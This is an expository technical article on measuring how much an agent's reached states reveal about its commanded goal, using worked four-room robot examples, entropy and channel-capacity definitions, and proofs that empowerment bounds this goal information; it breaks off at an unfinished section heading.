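# Mutual information between goals and future states as a measure of goal-directedness, and empowerment as its upper bound

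## Goal-conditioned agents, information and empowerment

A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal as one of its inputs, so its actions can depend on that goal. Examples include a robot arm that follows typed instructions and a program that drives a simulated vehicle to coordinates entered by its operator. Such an agent can accept a goal and still behave just as it would have without one. To find out whether the goal makes a difference, a tester can draw goals at random, record where the agent ends up, and calculate the mutual information between the goal and the end state, which is the number of bits the end state carries about the goal. This measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which also gives an upper bound on it: the most information the agent's actions can transmit to the future state. This bound is called empowerment, and its exact definition depends on the agent,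 in particular on whether the agent reacts to what it observes along the way.

### When the instruction makes no difference

Idle goals occur in robotics. Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined several of these models that succeed on more than 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard collection of simulated manipulation tasks. When they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with the string "fdsgfdsgsd", the robot arm followed nearly the same path and still went for the salad dressing.

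Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, attribute the problem to the training data. People collect robot demonstrations by repeating one task in one scene, so the image alone is enough to identify the task. On 24 tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, a model that never received instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, against 47.8% for a model that had them. In one part of LIBERO, where the same arrangement of bowls, stove and drawer goes with several different tasks, the success rates were 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them. Because the two models were trained separately, their similar scores on RoboCasa show that the benchmark hardly requires instructions, but not whether a model that receives instructions uses them.

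The direct test is to change the instruction while keeping the scene the same. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that, under a new instruction in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original training task in 78.6% of trials, and π0.5 in 60.9%. Some changes of wording do affect behavior. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7, react strongly to an empty instruction or one with its directions reversed, but comparatively little to one that names an object absent from the scene. Their method detects whether language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the same two models' success rates fall by at least 42 percentage points when testers swap object positions or change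 the task, so an instruction can influence a model's actions without being used correctly. Mutual information registers any influence, whether or not the model interprets the instruction correctly.

### A robot and four rooms

A small example is enough to explain the definitions. A robot stands in a hub with doors to the north, east, south and west, each leading to a different room. An operator picks one of the four rooms at random, each with probability 1/4, and tells the robot which one. The robot makes one move, and the operator records which room the robot is in.

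Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents improve by trial and reward, has standard terms for this setup. The *state* s is the situation at a given moment, here the robot's position in the hub or one of the rooms. An *action* a is something the robot can do in that state, here taking one of the four doors. The *transition probability* p(s'|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. If the motors work properly, taking the north door from the hub leads to the north room with probability 1. The *horizon* K is the number of steps between the start and when the tester looks, here one. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and a *goal-conditioned policy* π(a|s,g) also takes the goal g as input.

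*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) uses this set-up with finitely many states and actions and a policy that can vary between time steps. The goal stays fixed for a whole episode, which is one run from start to horizon. In the usual arrangement, described in *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025), the goal is sampled at the beginning of the episode and specifies an outcome that the agent should bring about. The distribution from which the tester draws the goal is the *goal prior*. The operator's prior over the four rooms is uniform.

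An obedient policy takes the door to the named room with probability 1. Another policy might always go north, whichever room the operator names. This second policy is also formally goal-conditioned, because it takes the goal as an input, and it succeeds in a quarter of the trials.

### Measuring information in bits

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a random goal G it is

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g),

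where the sum runs over all goals. Four equally likely rooms give log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which matches the two yes-or-no questions that an outsider would need to find out the room. An operator who names the north room half the time, and each of the others one time in six, produces about 1.79 bits. One who always says "north" produces none.

*Conditional entropy*, H(G|S'), is the uncertainty about the goal that remains, on average, after an observer sees the outcome S'. It is also called equivocation in communication theory. Suppose the obedient robot develops a steering fault, so that it goes through the door it chose half the time and through the next door clockwise the other half. An observer who finds it in the east room can infer that the command was "east" or "north", with equal probability. The same holds for every other room, so H(G|S') is 1 bit.

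*Mutual information* is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(G;S') = H(G) − H(G|S').

This is 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the robot with the steering fault. It is 2 bits once the steering is repaired, because an observer can then infer the command from the room. It is 0 for the robot that always goes north, because its room gives no information about the command. The quantity is symmetric, so it also equals H(S') − H(S'|G), which is how much knowing the command reduces uncertainty about the room.

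The same formula explains why some robots ignore their instructions. Lian and colleagues consider the mutual information between an action a and the instruction ℓ, given the camera image v. It cannot exceed H(ℓ|v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. If each image in the training set appears with only one instruction, H(ℓ|v) is zero, and so is the mutual information, however the model behaves. To learn anything about the agent, a tester therefore has to draw the goals independently of the scene. The operator in the hub does this, so the robot's behaviour can remove up to the full 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal.

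A *noisy channel* is any process that turns an input X into an output Y with fixed probabilities p(y|x). Telephone lines are the classic case. The step from the chosen door to the room is a channel as well, and the steering fault makes it noisy. How much information gets through depends partly on how the sender picks the inputs, and the *channel capacity* is the most that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

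C = max I(X;Y), with the maximum over all distributions p(x).

Suppose the steering works but the east door leads to the north room. A robot that picks its four doors equally often lands in the north room half the time and in the south and west rooms a quarter of the time each, so the mutual information is 1.5 bits. If it uses the north and east doors half as often as the other two, the three rooms become equally likely and the mutual information rises to the capacity, log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The capacity depends only on the doors and corridors, so it is the same for any robot in the hub.

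The *data-processing inequality* connects the goal to the channel. If X influences Y, Y influences Z, and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) can exceed neither I(X;Y) nor I(Y;Z), because no later step restores information lost in an earlier one. For example, a robot with perfect steering might have a microphone that separates "north" and "east" from "south" and "west" but cannot separate the words within each pair. At most 1 bit gets from the command to the choice of door, so at most 1 bit reaches the room. The steering fault imposes the same limit, even if the robot hears perfectly. Both arguments assume that the command affects the room only through a choice of door that the robot makes before it sees anything further, so a robot that looks around and corrects its course needs a different argument.

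### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure that does not involve commanded goals. They wanted a general rule by which an organism or a robot could tell good situations from bad ones without a new utility function for every task. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* gives the example of the board game Othello, where players do well to keep many moves available, and notes that people and animals seek money, status and control before they know what they will use them for. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

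To put a number on this, Klyubin and colleagues treat acting as a form of communication. The agent sends a message by carrying out n actions in a row, and it receives the message through its own sensor after the last of them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ),

where the maximum runs over all probability distributions over sequences of n actions, and Sₙ is the sensor reading at the end. (If the sensor reports the full state, Sₙ is simply the state after n steps.) An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero. One that can reliably bring about two distinguishable readings has 1 bit.

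When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable outcomes. The actions leave no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the outcome, which is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. On an infinite grid, an agent that can stay put or move to one of the four adjacent cells can be in 5 different places after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits for one step, log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits for two and log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits for five.

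Klyubin and colleagues then added a box to the grid and recalculated five-step empowerment. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment near it falls slightly, to as low as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and the sensor reading includes the box's position, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now choose between combinations of its own position and the box's. If the box's position is removed from the sensor reading, empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box. Empowerment therefore depends on what is recorded about the future, which someone has to choose. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, allows a whole sequence of sensor readings to be used instead of only the last one.

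In both papers the agent can choose any sequence of actions, regardless of the state of its surroundings. This version later became known as *open-loop* empowerment. Its inventors knew that an agent that knew its surroundings might have a larger capacity, but they left that more general case aside.

Because its definition takes a maximum, empowerment also depends on what the agent could do, not on what it actually does. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a property of the state, the dynamics of the environment and the action space, and not of the policy. In the hub, with all four doors working and a horizon of one step, empowerment is 2 bits for both the obedient robot and the robot that always goes north. If someone locks the doors, it drops to zero for both.

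### How goals entered the picture

Goal-conditioned policies are older than empowerment. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton's 1992 feudal reinforcement learning as an early example. Leslie Kaelbling's work on learning to achieve goals followed in 1993. Researchers in this area usually scored an agent by reward or by its distance from the goal, and did not use information measures.

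*Skills* linked empowerment to goal-conditioned agents. In 2016 Karol Gregor, Danilo Rezende and Daan Wierstra replaced the action sequence in the empowerment formula with a label that the agent samples itself and that selects a whole way of behaving. Later methods trained agents to behave in ways that make these labels easy to recognise. The label plays the same role in the formula as a goal set by an operator, and Jongwook Choi and colleagues used this similarity in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) to treat goal-reaching as a form of empowerment. "Empowerment" now referred to two kinds of quantity, which *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) separates. *Potential* empowerment is a maximum and rates a state, while *effective* empowerment rates a particular set of policies in that state. The information that an agent's behaviour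 carries about its commanded goal is a form of effective empowerment.

In 2026 two groups put that information and empowerment into one inequality. Modirshanechi and colleagues, whose name for the first quantity is goal-behaviour mutual information, proved for deterministic environments that

I(G;S'|s) ≤ E(s),

where s is the starting state, S' the state after K steps and E(s) the K-step empowerment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call it goal revelation. They proved a version for agents that react to what they observe, in environments that may be random, with a definition of empowerment to match. A neutral name for the left-hand side is *goal information*. In the hub with four working doors it is 2 bits for the obedient robot and 0 for the one that always goes north, under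 the same ceiling of 2. With the east door opening on the north room, the obedient robot manages 1.5 bits and the ceiling is 1.58.

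## Measuring how much the reached state says about the commanded goal

To measure goal information, a tester places the agent in a start state s, draws a goal g from the goal prior p(g), runs the agent's policy for that goal and records an outcome s'. After many repetitions the tester has a separate distribution of outcomes for each goal, p(s'|g,s). Averaging these over the goal prior gives p(s'|s), the distribution that an onlooker would see without knowing the goals. Goal information compares the two:

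I(G;S'|s) = Σ p(g) p(s'|g,s) log₂ [p(s'|g,s) / p(s'|s)],

where the sum runs over all goals and outcomes. A term is positive when the outcome is more common under that goal than it is overall, and negative when it is less common. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if every goal leads to the same distribution of outcomes.

The lowercase s means that the information is calculated at one start state. Averaging this information over many start states gives a single figure, I(G;S'|S).

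A single episode can't be scored, because a robot that is told "east" and goes east might always go east. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that mutual information describes the whole collection of behaviours that a policy produces for different goals. An agent can therefore reach the maximum even if anyone who knows the goal can predict each episode completely.

### Guessing the goal and predicting the outcome

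The formula splits into a difference of entropies in two ways. The first is

I(G;S'|s) = H(G) − H(G|S',s),

the entropy of the goal minus the equivocation. *Unsupervised Control Through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (2018), which presents a method for training goal-reaching agents, describes this as a cooperative game. An imitator receives a goal state and takes a fixed number of actions. A teacher then looks only at the final state and has to guess which of several possible goals the imitator received. The better the imitator's behaviour separates the goals, the easier the teacher's job. With N equally likely goals the score cannot exceed log₂ N bits, however large the environment is.

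The second split is

I(G;S'|s) = H(S'|s) − H(S'|G,s).

The first term measures how much outcomes vary across all goals, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome remains once the goal is known. The score is high only when outcomes vary a lot overall but little for any given goal.

Neither a high H(S'|s) nor a low H(S'|G,s) is enough on its own. A robot in the hub that ignores the operator and picks a door at random visits all four rooms equally often, so H(S'|s) is 2 bits. Knowing the command does not help anyone predict the room, so H(S'|G,s) is also 2 bits and the difference is zero. The robot that always goes north always reaches the same room, so both entropies are zero and the difference is again zero.

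Goals that never vary cause a similar problem. If the operator only ever says "north", the equivocation H(G|S) is zero because there is nothing to guess, but the score is also zero. *Skew-Fit* (2019), another training method, handles H(G) and H(G|S) separately. It relies on ordinary goal-reaching algorithms to reduce the equivocation, since a policy that always reaches its goal has H(G|S) = 0, and adds a procedure that keeps the goals varied so that H(G) stays high.

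Equivocation can arise at two points between the command and the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues group together all goals for which the policy behaves identically and call the group Z. The equivocation is then a sum:

H(G|S',s) = H(G|Z,s) + H(Z|S',s).

They call the first part aliasing, which occurs when different goals produce the same behaviour. They call the second ambiguity, which occurs when different behaviours lead to outcomes an observer cannot tell apart. The robot whose microphone confuses "north" with "east" and "south" with "west" loses 1 bit to aliasing, and the robot with the steering fault loses 1 bit to ambiguity. If a hundred commands trigger only two behaviours, the outcome can carry at most 1 bit about the command, even if the agent performs both flawlessly.

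To see how large the two parts typically are, they generated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five equally likely goals. The agent always took the action most likely to reach its goal. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty, an average of 1.69 remained because of ambiguity, which comes from the environment's randomness, and 0.14 because of aliasing, which comes from goals sharing an action. That left about 0.50 bits of goal information.

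### The four rooms in numbers

Now suppose the robot in the hub reaches the named room 70% of the time and each of the other three rooms 10% of the time. The table gives the probability of each room for each command.

| Commanded room | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| East | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| South | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

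The operator gives each command a quarter of the time, so the overall frequency of a room is the average of its column, which is 0.25 in every case. The room therefore has an entropy of 2 bits. For someone who knows the command, the entropy is that of a single row:

H(S'|G,s) = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 1.36 bits.

The goal information is 2 − 1.36, or about 0.64 bits. Calculating it from the reached state back to the command gives the same result. An observer who finds the robot in the east room assigns a probability of 0.7 to the command "east" and 0.1 to each of the others, which again leaves 1.36 bits of uncertainty.

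In the original sum, a correct arrival contributes log₂ 2.8 ≈ 1.485 bits, because a state is reached 0.7/0.25 = 2.8 times as often under its own command as overall. A wrong arrival contributes log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.322 bits, because a state is reached only 0.4 times as often under another state's command as overall, so the arrival is evidence for the wrong command. Weighting these contributions by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.64 bits.

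| Robot | H(S'\|s) | H(S'\|G,s) | Goal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes north | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a door at random | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Right room 70% of the time | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Always obeys | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot that is right 70% of the time gets less than a third of the maximum, so the score is not a percentage of success. (A robot that always took the door opposite the named one would also score 2 bits, since its room identifies the command perfectly.)

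### What the tester has to choose

These numbers depend on the robot, the goal prior, the horizon, the outcome variable and how finely the tester describes states.

The score depends on the goal prior, so it can change even when the robot does not. With the operator who says "north" half the time, the obedient robot's score falls from 2 bits to 1.79, the entropy of that prior, and the score of the robot that is right 70% of the time falls from 0.64 to 0.57 bits. Modirshanechi and colleagues use a uniform prior because they want a general-purpose test that does not favour any task, and they extend most of their results to other priors in an appendix. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also use a uniform prior unless they have a reason not to, but they allow a prior based on the actual frequencies of goals in a population of users. They treat the prior as expressing the ignorance of whoever is trying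 to infer the goal.

The list of goals matters as much as their probabilities. Suppose the operator adds a fifth command, "cellar", that no door can satisfy, and gives all five commands equally often, which raises the initial uncertainty to 2.32 bits. If the robot obeys the other four commands but picks a door at random when it hears "cellar", its score drops to 1.6 bits. If it always responds to "cellar" by going north, it scores 1.92. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) describes the corresponding problem in training, where an agent learns fewer skills than it could if the designer's range of goals is much smaller than the region it can reach, and learns redundant skills if the range is much larger. A score in bits is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the goals.

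The goal information depends on the horizon, the number of moves the robot makes before the tester records its state. Suppose the robot starts in a closet, two moves from the hub. After one or two moves, it is in the same place under every command, so the goal information is zero. After three moves, the goal information is 2 bits. A tester who stops after one or two moves will wrongly conclude that the robot ignores its goal.

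Information can also be lost over a longer horizon. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) proves that the information between a single action and a future state never increases as that state gets further away in time. The proof relies on the fact that once the state at step k is known, the earlier action doesn't help predict later states. This result does not carry over directly to a commanded goal, because a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input at every step. Information about the goal can rise as the agent approaches its destination, stay level if it waits there, and fall if it moves on.

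**The outcome variable.** A robot that visits the named room and then returns to the hub shows why it matters what the tester records. After two steps the robot is always in the hub, so its position carries no information about the command, although its route carries all of it. The outcome variable can be the endpoint, the sequence of states, or the full trajectory, which includes the actions as well. Modirshanechi and colleagues note that these are ordered:

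I(G;S_K|s) ≤ I(G;S₁,…,S_K|s) ≤ I(G;τ|s),

where τ is the full trajectory. This follows from the data-processing inequality, since each shorter record is a part of the longer one.

As a compromise, the tester can record the state at a random step t, picked with probability (1−γ)γ^(t−1), where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Earlier steps are more likely to be picked, but later ones become more likely as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.5, the tester picks the first step half the time, so they find the returning robot in the named room with probability 1/2 and in the hub otherwise, which gives a score of 1 bit.

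| Outcome variable | Robot stays in the named room | Robot returns to the hub |
|---|---|---|
| State after one step | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| State after two steps | 2 bits | 0 |
| Both states, in order | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| State at a random step, γ = 0.5 | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Modirshanechi and colleagues argue that the choice of outcome variable should depend on what counts as reaching a goal. If the agent has to be at the goal at exactly step K, the variable should be the state at step K. If it should spend as much time as possible at the goal, with earlier visits counting more, the variable should be the state at a discounted random time. If it only has to reach the goal once before a deadline, they propose a new variable that records, for every state, whether the agent reached it in time and how soon.

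These criteria can require different behaviour in the same place. In their counterexample, an agent wants to cross a river. It can walk three steps over a bridge or try to jump from either of the first two spots along the way, and a failed jump ends the attempt. Suppose the jump succeeds 8% of the time from the first spot and 10% from the second, and that γ is 0.5. If the agent must be across at exactly step two, it should walk one step and then jump. If it has a two-step deadline and arriving sooner is worth more, it should jump at once. If the goal persists indefinitely, it should take the bridge. A tester who uses the wrong outcome variable may therefore penalise an agent that is pursuing its goal well.

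Merging states can never increase goal information, again by the data-processing inequality. If the operator's sensor groups the north room with the east and the south room with the west, the obedient robot scores 1 bit instead of 2, and the robot that is right 70% of the time scores 0.28 instead of 0.64. Finer descriptions can raise the score. Suppose the robot that always goes north parks on a different floor tile for each command. It scores 0 if the tester records rooms and 2 bits if the tester records tiles. Whether this counts as steering depends on whether anyone cares which tile it parks on. Finer descriptions also require more episodes for a reliable estimate.

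Often the goal concerns only part of the state, such as an agent's location but not its speed. In that case, Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest measuring information about the goal-relevant variables alone. In *Mutual Information-based State-Control for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2020) use "goal state" for the variable of interest, such as the position of a block on a table, and "environment goal" for the value it should take in a particular episode. In these terms, goal information is the mutual information between the environment goal and the resulting goal state. Zhao and colleagues maximise a different quantity, the mutual information between the goal state and the parts of the world that the agent controls directly, such as its gripper, which doesn't involve a commanded goal. Simulated robot arms trained on this quantity alone learned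 to push, slide and lift objects, but not to put them anywhere in particular.

### When goals depend on the starting point

The tester has to draw goals independently of the start state, or an agent that does nothing can appear to steer toward them. Suppose a robot has a dead battery, so it never moves, and is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. The operator prefers nearby goals, and names the room the robot is already in 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

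Pooling all the episodes and tabulating commands against final rooms gives the table above, with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. The dead robot has a success rate of 70% and an apparent goal information of 0.64 bits, the same as a working robot that starts in the hub and usually reaches the commanded room. The dead robot gets these scores only because the operator matched the goals to its location.

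Conditioning on the start state removes the effect. Among the episodes in which the robot starts in the east room, it ends in the east room whatever the command, so H(S'|s) is zero and so is I(G;S'|s). The same is true of the other three rooms. In general,

I(G;S') ≤ I(G;S) + I(G;S'|S),

where S is the start state. The first term on the right is information that was there before the agent acted, and the second is what its behaviour added. For the dead robot the first term is 0.64 bits and the second is zero.

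Even with conditioning on the start state, a test is badly designed if the start state helps predict the goal, because this lowers the maximum score. With this operator, the uncertainty about the goal given the start state is only 1.36 bits, so even a robot that always obeyed could not score higher. If the operator always named the room the robot was already in, every robot would score zero. Robot demonstrations have the same defect when the scene already identifies the task.

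Conditioning also doesn't help with anything the state description omits. Suppose a puck is sliding through the hub, and an operator sees its direction and names the room ahead of it. If the tester records only that the puck started in the hub, the start state is the same every time and the puck scores 2 bits. Drawing the goal at random, regardless of the situation, prevents this because the goal is then independent of the puck's direction, whether or not the tester records it.

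The tester still needs to condition on the start state when goals are chosen independently of it. Suppose the commands are "forward", "right", "back" and "left", and a robot that obeys perfectly starts in the hub facing a random direction. Given its initial direction, each command leads to a different room, and the score is 2 bits. If the tester pools all the initial directions, every command leads to every room equally often, and the score is zero. When goals are independent of the start state, pooling start states can lower the score but cannot raise it.

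### Information in actions and information in states

A goal can change an agent's actions without changing the state it reaches. If all four doors are locked, the obedient robot will push against whichever door the operator names but stay in the hub. An observer could tell exactly which command the robot received from its action, but would learn nothing about the command from its final position.

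I(A;G|S) measures the information about the goal carried by the action A that the agent takes in state S. For the robot behind locked doors, it is 2 bits, while I(G;S'|s) is zero. With the steering fault, I(A;G|S) is still 2 bits, but I(G;S'|s) is 1 bit. For a single decision, the data-processing inequality means that the outcome can't carry more information about the goal than the action does. Over several decisions, the information from each action can add up. If an agent passes two forks and each turn depends on a different part of its instructions, each action may carry 1 bit about the goal and the destination may carry 2.

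Researchers have studied information in actions mainly as a cost or as a signal to others. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What Do You Want to do Today?*, started from the observation that processing information takes energy, and asked how little an organism needs to know about its own goal to do well. They defined *relevant goal information* as the smallest I(G;A|S) with which an agent can achieve a given level of reward. To calculate it, they looked for the policy that minimises

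I(G;A|S) − β E[U],

where E[U] is the expected reward and β sets how much reward matters relative to information.

In a grid of six connected rooms, where any cell in a room could be the goal, an agent with half the goal information that optimal behaviour requires still achieved close to 90% of the maximum reward. The need for information was high in the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, and often lower in doorways, where only two moves are useful. It peaked a little way in front of doorways, where the agent had to commit to one room or another. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011) automatically chooses as subgoals the places where the agent needs new information about its goal. *InfoBot* (2019) applies a similar penalty during training, so that the agent follows a default behaviour unless consulting the goal is worthwhile.

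Van Dijk and colleagues noticed that an agent that uses little information about its goal also gives little away to anyone watching. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, turned this into a training method. They wrote the information in actions as an average of

KL[π(a|s,g) ‖ π₀(a|s)],

where π₀ is the agent's habit, meaning its policy averaged over all goals. The KL divergence measures how far the policy for a particular goal departs from that habit. Adding a multiple of this average to the reward encourages an agent to reveal its goal, and subtracting it encourages concealment.

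One experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. An agent with an incentive to reveal its goal moved mostly left or right from the start, while one with an incentive to hide it went up as far as it could before turning. A second agent, which had to work out the goal by watching the first, took about 30% longer to reach it when the first was hiding its goal.

Strouse and colleagues ran the same experiment with the information in states, I(S;G), and obtained similar policies. Moves in that grid are deterministic, so different actions nearly always lead to different paths. An observer can use the information in actions only by seeing both the states and the actions, which is unrealistic when the actions are the torques on a robot's joints. To use the information in states, an observer needs to see only the states, but training then requires counting how often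 the agent visits each state under each goal. Their version also includes every state along the way, pooled over random starting positions, so it differs from the information in an endpoint reached from a fixed start.

A tester who wants to know whether an agent steers the world needs to measure the states it reaches. If the outcome variable also included the agent's actions, the robot behind locked doors would get a perfect score. Measuring the actions separately still helps to locate a fault. If neither the actions nor the outcomes carry information about the goal, the agent is ignoring its instructions. If only the actions do, the instructions are affecting the agent's behaviour, and the information is lost between the behaviour and the recorded outcome.

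## Why empowerment is an upper bound when actions are chosen in advance

An open-loop agent receives its goal, chooses all K actions at once, and then carries them out without observing the resulting states. Let A = (A₁, …, A_K) be the action sequence. For such an agent, goal information can't exceed open-loop empowerment. The proof has three steps and holds for any goal prior and any policy, including one that pursues the wrong goals.

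### The proof

Each episode runs in a fixed order. The tester draws a goal, the agent picks an action sequence with probability p(a|g,s), and the environment turns the sequence into an outcome with probability p(s'|s,a). The joint probability is therefore

p(g,a,s'|s) = p(g) p(a|g,s) p(s'|s,a).

The goal does not appear in the last factor, so someone who knows the start state and the actions can't predict the outcome any better by learning the goal. Therefore, I(G;S'|A,s) = 0.

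The second step uses the *chain rule*, which splits the information that two variables jointly carry about a third. The split works in either order:

I(A;S'|s) + I(G;S'|A,s) = I(G;S'|s) + I(A;S'|G,s).

The second term on the left is zero, which leaves

I(G;S'|s) = I(A;S'|s) − I(A;S'|G,s).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(G;S'|s) ≤ I(A;S'|s). This is the data-processing inequality again, with the loss written out as I(A;S'|G,s).

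The third step compares the agent with every other way of using the same actions. Averaged over goals, the agent picks sequence a with probability p(a|s) = Σ p(g) p(a|g,s). This is one distribution over action sequences, and empowerment is the maximum over all of them. Therefore

I(G;S'|s) ≤ I(A;S'|s) ≤ E(s).

The first inequality is strict when the agent makes choices that affect the outcome but do not depend on the goal. Suppose the operator in the hub uses only two commands, one meaning "north or west" and the other "south or east", and the robot tosses a coin to decide between the two permitted doors. The room carries 2 bits about the robot's choice of door, but only 1 bit about the command. The other bit comes from the coin toss, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it *goal-blind influence*. They call the difference between I(A;S'|s) and empowerment the *capacity margin*. It appears when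 the agent does not use action sequences at the frequencies needed to reach the channel's capacity. The obedient robot with four working doors and four equally likely commands has neither loss, so it meets the bound.

### What the proof assumes

The first step fails if the goal can affect the outcome other than through the agent's actions. Suppose all four doors are locked and the robot stands still, but a porter with a key overhears each command and carries the robot to the named room. The goal information is 2 bits, even though the robot's empowerment is zero because nothing it does affects where it ends up.

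Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study a robot that assists a person with a goal, and they exclude this case by assuming that the robot has no access to the goal. The robot may still respond to the state of the world, and they treat its behaviour as part of the environment. The same assumption works in the porter example. If the porter can't hear the commands but carries the robot through whichever door the robot pushes against, the robot has 2 bits of empowerment and the bound holds.

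The porter who overhears the command causes a second problem if the robot pushes against the named door. The door it pushes then matches the room it reaches in every episode, so the recorded actions and outcomes share 2 bits of information, although pushing has no effect. The command is a common cause of both. Salge, Glackin and Polani avoid this by defining the channel through intervention, where the tester sets the action independently of everything else and observes what follows. If the tester picked the door at random, the room would still match the operator's command but would no longer match the door, so the tester would correctly conclude that the robot's empowerment is zero.

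The start state s also has to include whatever the agent knows at the start. Suppose the robot's four actions are "forward", "right", "back" and "left", and it begins in the hub facing a random direction that the tester does not record. Each action leads to each room equally often, so the tester calculates an empowerment of zero. But a robot with a compass can work out which action leads to the named room, so it scores 2 bits. If the tester adds the direction to the start state, empowerment becomes 2 bits whichever way the robot is facing. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that average empowerment never falls when the calculation takes more of the situation into account.

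Both sides of the inequality must use the same actions and the same outcome variable. If the tester counts only the four doors as actions, but the robot can also stay in the hub, five equally likely commands including "stay" produce log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of goal information, more than the 2 bits of empowerment calculated from the doors alone. Using different outcome variables can cause the same error, so the 2 bits of goal information in the route of the robot that returns to the hub must be compared with the capacity of the channel from actions to routes, not to final positions.

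The remaining assumption is that the agent chooses its actions in advance. If an agent observes a random environment and adjusts its actions in response, the mutual information between its goals and future states can exceed the capacity of the channel from fixed action sequences to future states. The bound therefore needs a different definition of empowerment for such an agent.

### Deterministic environments

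In a deterministic environment, each action in a given state has exactly one result, so the start state and the actions so far determine the current state. An agent that observes the environment as it acts therefore sees nothing it couldn't have predicted. This is why the proof by Modirshanechi and colleagues also covers such agents.

The proof replaces the goal-conditioned agent with one that receives no goal. The new agent privately draws a pretend goal from the tester's prior at the start, then behaves as the original agent would with that goal, so its actions and outcomes have the same joint distribution as before. Because it receives no goal, it is one of the agents over which empowerment takes the maximum, provided the definition of empowerment allows policies with memory, since the agent has to remember its pretend goal. In a deterministic environment, the pretend goal can influence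 the final state only through the actions. By the data-processing inequality, the mutual information between the goal and the final state is therefore at most that between the actions and the final state, which is at most empowerment.

As on the open grid, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, counting only those the agent can reach in exactly K steps. Suppose each of the four rooms has a single door, leading back to the hub, and the robot has to move at every step. Starting from the hub, it is always back there after two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0, although it can visit any of the four rooms on the way. If the robot can also wait, it can be in any of the four rooms or the hub after two steps, and its empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits.

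Even the best possible policy may fall short of the bound. In the example that Modirshanechi and colleagues use to show this, an agent in state s has two actions, one leading to state g₁ and the other to state g₂. Its one-step empowerment is 1 bit. The tester draws the goal uniformly from all three states, including s itself, which the agent cannot reach because it has to leave. The agent does best if it treats the impossible goal like one of the other two. It might go to g₁ for the goals s and g₁, and to g₂ only for g₂. It then ends up in g₁ two thirds of the time, and the goal information is

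h(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits,

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x) is the entropy of an event that has probability x.

To reach 1 bit, the agent would have to visit both states equally often and make its destination fully predictable from the goal. It cannot do both with three equally likely goals. If the agent tosses a coin whenever it receives the impossible goal, it visits the two states equally often, but its destination is then random for that goal, so the goal information drops to 2/3 of a bit.

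By the same reasoning, when N goals are equally likely and M states are reachable, a policy can meet the bound only if N is a multiple of M. Four commands don't divide evenly among three rooms, so the obedient robot scored 1.5 bits against a bound of 1.58 when its east door opened on the north room. With far fewer goals than reachable states, the gap can be very large.

The tester can sometimes close the gap by changing the prior over goals. In the three-state example, naming g₂ half the time and each of the other goals a quarter of the time makes the agent's two destinations equally likely, so the same policy scores exactly 1 bit.

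### A noisy action

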